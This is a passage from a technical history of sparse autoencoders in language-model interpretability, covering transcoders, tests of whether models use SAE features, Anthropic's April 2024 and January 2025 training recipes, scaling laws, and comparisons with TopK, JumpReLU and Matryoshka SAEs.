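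The main advantage was for tracing circuits. With an ordinary SAE on MLP activations, an earlier feature can affect a later one only through all the MLP's neurons, and the effect of each neuron depends on the rest of the input. A sparse network that replaces the whole MLP layer reads directly from the residual stream. If an earlier feature *i* writes $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ there and a later feature *j* reads with encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_j$, then, leaving aside normalisation, feature *i* adds

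$$f_i\,(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

to the pre-activation of feature *j*. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

Networks of this kind are now known as transcoders. Dunefsky and others used them in 2024 to analyse how GPT-2 picks a number greater than an earlier one, according to Leask and colleagues. Anthropic also uses transcoders in its circuit tracing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of the cases it examines is a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training.

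### Does the model use its features?

A feature can make sense to a person without playing any part in the model's computation. Automated scores can't rule this out, as the October 2023 control with shuffled weights had suggested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs often get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained Pythia models and on models with random weights.

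Jack Lindsey examined the question more directly in Anthropic's April update. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled tokens on which it was active, set its activation to zero or doubled it, and ran the rest of the model on the changed activations. He then measured how much the model's loss rose and compared this with the effect of other changes.

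One control changed the activations in random directions. Lindsey thought this was arguably too weak, because activations probably vary more in some directions than in others. An SAE learns the directions that matter for reconstruction, while a random change may be mostly in directions the model hardly uses. He therefore added a stronger baseline and also compared the features with more structured changes of the same size. He concluded that models respond to feature values significantly more than expected by chance, but called the results preliminary.

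Wes Gurnee reported a more worrying result in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024). He replaced GPT-2 small's activations either with an SAE's reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. If SAE errors were random noise, both replacements should change the model's predictions by about the same amount. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Shortening the true activations to the length of the reconstructions had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause.

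Gurnee suggested that SAEs may leave out features that the model needs, or that random points may be a bad comparison. One commenter argued that the result might even favour SAEs. A random change is nearly at right angles to every direction that later layers read, so the model may filter it out as interference, but an error along real feature directions would still affect those layers. Gurnee thought this made sense but expected the full explanation to be more complicated, because the damage varied widely from token to token.

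The dispute depended on what counts as a fair random direction. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim used random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. He moved each activation towards either a real or a random one, and the output changed sooner when the target was real. He later lost confidence in this result. Moving from **x** towards **y** means adding a multiple of **y** − **x**, which also removes part of **x**. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) showed that this removal has a large effect of its own. They think it may be related to Lindsey's finding that setting a feature to zero had a much larger effect than doubling it.

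Lee and Heimersheim's improved baseline is the difference between two random activations with realistic covariance, neither of which is the original activation. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful compared with this baseline, although how closely they matched it varied between layers. Features did less well than in Lindsey's test. They always had more effect than uniformly random directions, but whether their effect exceeded the improved baseline's depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Features from sparser SAEs had more effect. An important difference between the two tests is that Lee and Heimersheim pushed features that were inactive in the text, while Lindsey changed active ones.

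*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tried to build realistic activations out of SAE features. Small changes to GPT-2's own activations hardly affect the model, but small changes to the synthetic ones affected it more, even when these matched statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of features. A list of active features therefore seems to leave out something that affects how the model responds.

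The evidence from larger models is even less favourable. *Finding features in transformers* (March 2026) compared SAE features in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B with directions found by a simpler method. One such direction was the average activation on thirty Mandarin prompts minus the average on the same prompts in English. Small changes along this direction strongly affected later layers. SAE features needed much larger changes and mostly behaved like random directions, whether they were strongly active on the prompt or chosen at random. The researchers take this as evidence that SAEs do not find the features that models compute with. The results are preliminary and cover only three contrasts (language, programming language and gender), and a difference between languages may combine many features.

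An ordinary SAE never learns what its features do to the output, because its loss depends only on the activations. In April, Olah, Templeton, Bricken and Jermyn proposed changing that. They described features as having two sides: they represent something about the input, and they act on the output. Their proposal adds two terms to the SAE's loss, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's own loss:

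$$\alpha\,\|\mathbf{f}\odot\nabla_{\mathbf{f}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}\|_1+\beta\,\big|(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}\big|$$

The α term multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient, as in the Michael Jordan example, and pushes most features to have no effect on a given prediction. The β term penalises reconstruction errors by their estimated effect on the model, regardless of the errors' size. In a brief test on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the team did not consider the test conclusive.

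*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in ordinary SAEs on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored highly on both. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but those texts are a poor guide to what will happen when they strengthen the feature.

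## From April 2024: the training recipe and how it held up

In April 2024 Conerly, Templeton, Bricken, Marcus and Henighan published the recipe that had made resampling and ghost grads unnecessary. They chose its settings to lower the SAE's training loss, but acknowledged that a low loss is not the ultimate goal. They did not test every choice separately, so some may not be needed.

### The recipe

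Anthropic computes the features, the reconstruction and the loss as

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|W_{d,i}\|_2$$

and averages the loss over the data. $W_{d,i}$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, and $\|W_{d,i}\|_2$ is its length, the decoder norm. The pre-encoder bias is gone. Decoder directions can now have any length, because the penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder norm. The team believed that this was its most important change since October.

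Training goes as follows for activation vectors with *n* dimensions:

1. Shuffle the vectors and multiply them all by one constant, so that their average length is √*n*.
2. Start the decoder directions at random, all with the same length (0.1 is usually reasonable). Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and both biases at zero.
3. Train with Adam for about 200,000 steps, on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors. Set beta1 to 0.9, beta2 to 0.999 and the learning rate to 0.00005, without weight decay.
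4. Raise λ steadily from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of steps.
5. Whenever the gradient's norm exceeds 1, scale it down to 1.
6. Lower the learning rate steadily to zero over the last 20% of steps.

Step 1 gives λ the same meaning for different transformers. Without it, if one model's activations were ten times larger than another's, the squared error would be 100 times larger but the penalty only ten times larger, so the same λ would encourage sparsity much less.

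Anthropic did not explain why λ starts at zero, but the slow start fits its February account of dead features, in which the L1 penalty kills features before they learn a useful direction.

### Why the decoder norm is in the penalty

With a plain L1 penalty, an SAE can lower its loss by lengthening its decoder vectors and shrinking its activations to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this in October 2023 by fixing every decoder norm at one. The April penalty removes the incentive by multiplying each activation by its decoder norm. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a norm of 1 contributes the same vector to the reconstruction as it would with an activation of 0.4 and a norm of 10. The plain penalty would fall from 4λ to 0.4λ, but the April penalty is 4λ in both cases.

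The two approaches have the same best possible loss, because any SAE with free norms has an equivalent with unit norms and the same penalty. The benefit of the April version must therefore come from how training proceeds, and Anthropic did not say what that benefit was.

After training, the team rescales the SAE so that each feature's decoder vector has a norm of one, which makes activations easier to compare. For a feature with a decoder norm of 10, it divides the decoder vector by 10 and multiplies the encoder weights and bias by 10. An activation of 0.4 becomes 4, and the SAE's output stays the same.

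### Results on small models

The April update includes results for SAEs with 131,072 features, trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 activation vectors. That is about 0.8 billion vectors in total, a tenth of what the team used in October 2023.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
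| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP (layer 2) | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream (layer 2) | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The October SAE of this size recovered 94.5% of the loss on a one-layer model. The April result at λ = 5 is better, but the table shows how much this figure depends on λ.

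The team warned against relying on L0 when comparing runs. In some cases, training twice as long with half the features changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This is possible because a barely active feature adds as much to L0 as a strongly active one but adds almost nothing to the L1 penalty.

The loss kept falling as the team increased the number of features to several million, on transformers of various sizes. With the October settings, SAEs that large often had a higher loss, many dead features or many near-duplicates. A remaining known weakness is that SAEs with more features have worse reconstruction at the start of training, which the team thought might cause trouble at still larger sizes.

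### How large, and for how long?

Adding features or training steps lowers the loss but takes more compute. For a fixed input size, compute is proportional to features times steps, so training a million features for 100,000 steps takes as much compute as training half a million for 200,000. In the same update, Lindsey, Conerly, Templeton, Marcus and Henighan studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between features and steps. They varied both for SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer and looked for the lowest loss at each budget.

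Anthropic's team used the training loss at λ = 5 as a proxy for SAE quality. Losses at different values of λ are not comparable, so to choose λ, the team looked at which features were most useful. It also warned that loss tracks usefulness imperfectly and might stop tracking it in large enough SAEs.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported the trends from this kind of analysis for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same percentage. The best number of features and of training steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell as compute grew. The team extrapolated these trends to choose settings for its larger runs.

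### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with λ = 5. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

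In April the team had reported that less than 1% of features were dead. On Sonnet, the share was about 2% with 1 million features, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million. Going from 4 million features to 34 million therefore raised the number of live features only from about 2.7 million to 11.7 million. A feature counted as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens, so some dead features may have represented very rare things. But the recipe had not solved the problem for SAEs this large. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to help.

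The live features were still a success. One fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although the SAE had seen only text during training. For this feature and three others, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the feature's label. Strong activations matched consistently and weak ones less so. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to label, so the ratings do not show how good a typical feature is.

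Templeton and colleagues also found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large an SAE must be to have a feature for it. They could steer the model by changing its features. Some of the features they found related to deception, bias and dangerous content, but they cautioned that having a feature for lying does not mean that the model lies.

### OpenAI's alternative

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), first released in June 2024. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at *k*, so the main loss needs only the reconstruction error, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations.

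They tested for shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active features, then adjusting the activations to improve the reconstruction. On average, this raised the activations of ReLU SAEs but not those of TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the reconstruction gap between them, so shrinkage was not the only reason ReLU SAEs did worse. However, their ReLU baseline followed the October 2023 design, not the April recipe.

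Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4's residual stream. Only 7% of its features were dead, which they credit to two measures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic had also done, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, much as ghost grads did. Anthropic's April recipe lacked such a term, which may be why it left so many more dead features, but the two SAEs also differed in size and were trained on different models.

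Gao and colleagues also found a power law. With compute *C* measured as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used, the lowest normalised error was about

$$L(C) = 0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

The first term is an error that more compute would not remove. Halving the second term would take nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

They called this way of choosing an SAE's size "arguably unprincipled". People train language models to make predictions, so they want a lower prediction loss, but they train SAEs to find features, and reconstruction is only a means to that end. A larger SAE has more features to choose from, so it can reach a low error more easily even if its features are no better. In the extreme, an SAE with a separate feature for every possible activation vector would reconstruct every vector with one active feature and explain nothing. The objection also applies to Anthropic's scaling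 laws, because a penalty on activations doesn't prevent that outcome.

The alternative is to train each SAE until it stops improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so ten times as many features needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue forever, because each feature would eventually get almost no training data.

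Their results also show that an SAE can score high on loss recovered, the measure used in the April table, and still make the model much worse at predicting text. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### What a falling loss can hide

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines what an SAE does with extra features. In the simplest case, each extra feature represents the most common concept that the SAE does not yet capture. The loss then falls as a power law if the concept frequencies do.

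However, a model may represent some concepts as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, an SAE with an L1 penalty could keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with dozens of features, each active on a short arc. If adding features this way keeps lowering the loss for long enough, a larger SAE will use most of its new features on common concepts of this kind and miss rarer ones. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features had features for only 3 million concepts. The loss would still fall smoothly, so a scaling law would not reveal the problem.

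Michaud and colleagues did not establish whether this happens in real SAEs. The best evidence against it is that the effect disappeared when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be present more or less strongly. The SAEs then used about two features per dimension, and adding more features hardly helped.

### JumpReLU and the January 2025 recipe

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, replaced the ReLU activation function with JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. To ignore values below 2, an SAE with ReLU has to subtract 2 from everything, which turns a 3 into a 1. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 also removes the values below 2 but keeps the 3 as a 3.

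The threshold is hard to learn because moving it slightly usually changes nothing and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate gradient for values close to the threshold, which also let them penalise L0 directly and avoid shrinkage.

In January 2025 Anthropic adopted JumpReLU with its own penalty and training settings. In the table, $a_i$ is a feature's activation times its decoder norm, *n* is the input dimension and *m* is the number of features.

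| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature |
| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda\sum a_i$ | $\lambda\sum\tanh(4a_i)$ |
| Default λ | 5 | 20 |
| λ rises over | first 5% of steps | whole run |
| Penalty on features that do not fire | none | yes, with a weight of 0.000003 |
| Encoder at the start | transpose of the decoder | the same, times *n*/*m* |
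| Encoder bias at the start | zero | set so that about 10,000 features fire on each input |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

The team kept the data scaling, the Adam settings, the gradient clipping, the learning-rate decay, the decoder norm in the penalty, and the final conversion to norms of one.

The tanh penalty had failed in February 2024 because it produced too many features that fired very often. Anthropic did not explain why it now worked. The penalty on inactive features gives them a gradient, which the team found extremely helpful against dead features. This penalty's weight is tiny because almost every feature is inactive on any given token. A year after proposing ghost grads, the team was again using an extra loss term to reduce the number of dead features.

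Anthropic published no benchmarks with the new recipe, and few people seem to have tried it at first. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports an outside test. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU training method had needed about 2 billion tokens, and the penalty's weight barely affected L0 for roughly the first billion. With Anthropic's method, L0 responded promptly and training took far less data. The method also worked on toy problems, where DeepMind's never had.

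The test also compared the Anthropic method with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more than *k* active features and others fewer. The Anthropic method did better than BatchTopK at high L0 when the testers used 16 features at a time to detect known concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

### How ReLU SAEs compare

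Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven types for *SAEBench* and scored them on eight metrics. They cite the April update as the source of their ReLU type. The ReLU SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than any other type and did worse than all the others on four more metrics. One of those four metrics measures whether changing a few features can make the model say Paris is in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The ReLU SAEs did best only at detecting a concept with a single feature, when they had about 65,000 features and an L0 above 200.

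*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a squared error of 3.04 for a ReLU SAE and 1.91 for a TopK SAE, both at an L0 of about 80. Loss recovered was 92.9% for the ReLU SAE and 97.0% for the TopK SAE. All of the TopK features were alive, compared with 76% of the ReLU features. At an L0 of 320, however, 66% of the TopK features were alive, while a ReLU SAE with a similar L0 still had 76%.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features. Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that their early features also work without the later ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, they came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same pattern on artificial data with known features, where Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best despite poor reconstruction. This is a problem for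 how Anthropic developed the April recipe, since the team generally favoured any change that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues found that increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but worsened feature absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

### What people still use

Many of April's training settings have stayed in use longer than its ReLU design. The main example in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, still uses λ = 5 with a warm-up over the first 5% of steps, a learning rate of 0.00005 that decays over the last 20%, and batches of 4,096. But the guide calls SAEs with an L1 penalty a "legacy architecture" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. For JumpReLU, it offers Anthropic's January 2025 settings as the easier option.

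The settings also carry over to other kinds of SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains four types with batches of 2,048, a gradual start for the sparsity penalty and decay over the last 20% of training. Stevens's guide *Training SAEs*, last updated in November 2025, keeps the data scaling, the transposed encoder, Adam without weight decay and gradient clipping at 1.

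The change Anthropic considered most important has been less widely adopted. Stevens resets every decoder direction to length one after each step, as Bricken and colleagues did in October 2023. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also fixes the norms at one, even for its ReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so they do not need the norm-weighted version of it.

Anthropic still uses SAEs to study safety-relevant behaviour. One practical difficulty, described in its June 2026 update, is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson therefore trained an SAE on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. Asked to compare the two kinds of SAE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged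 features were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features.
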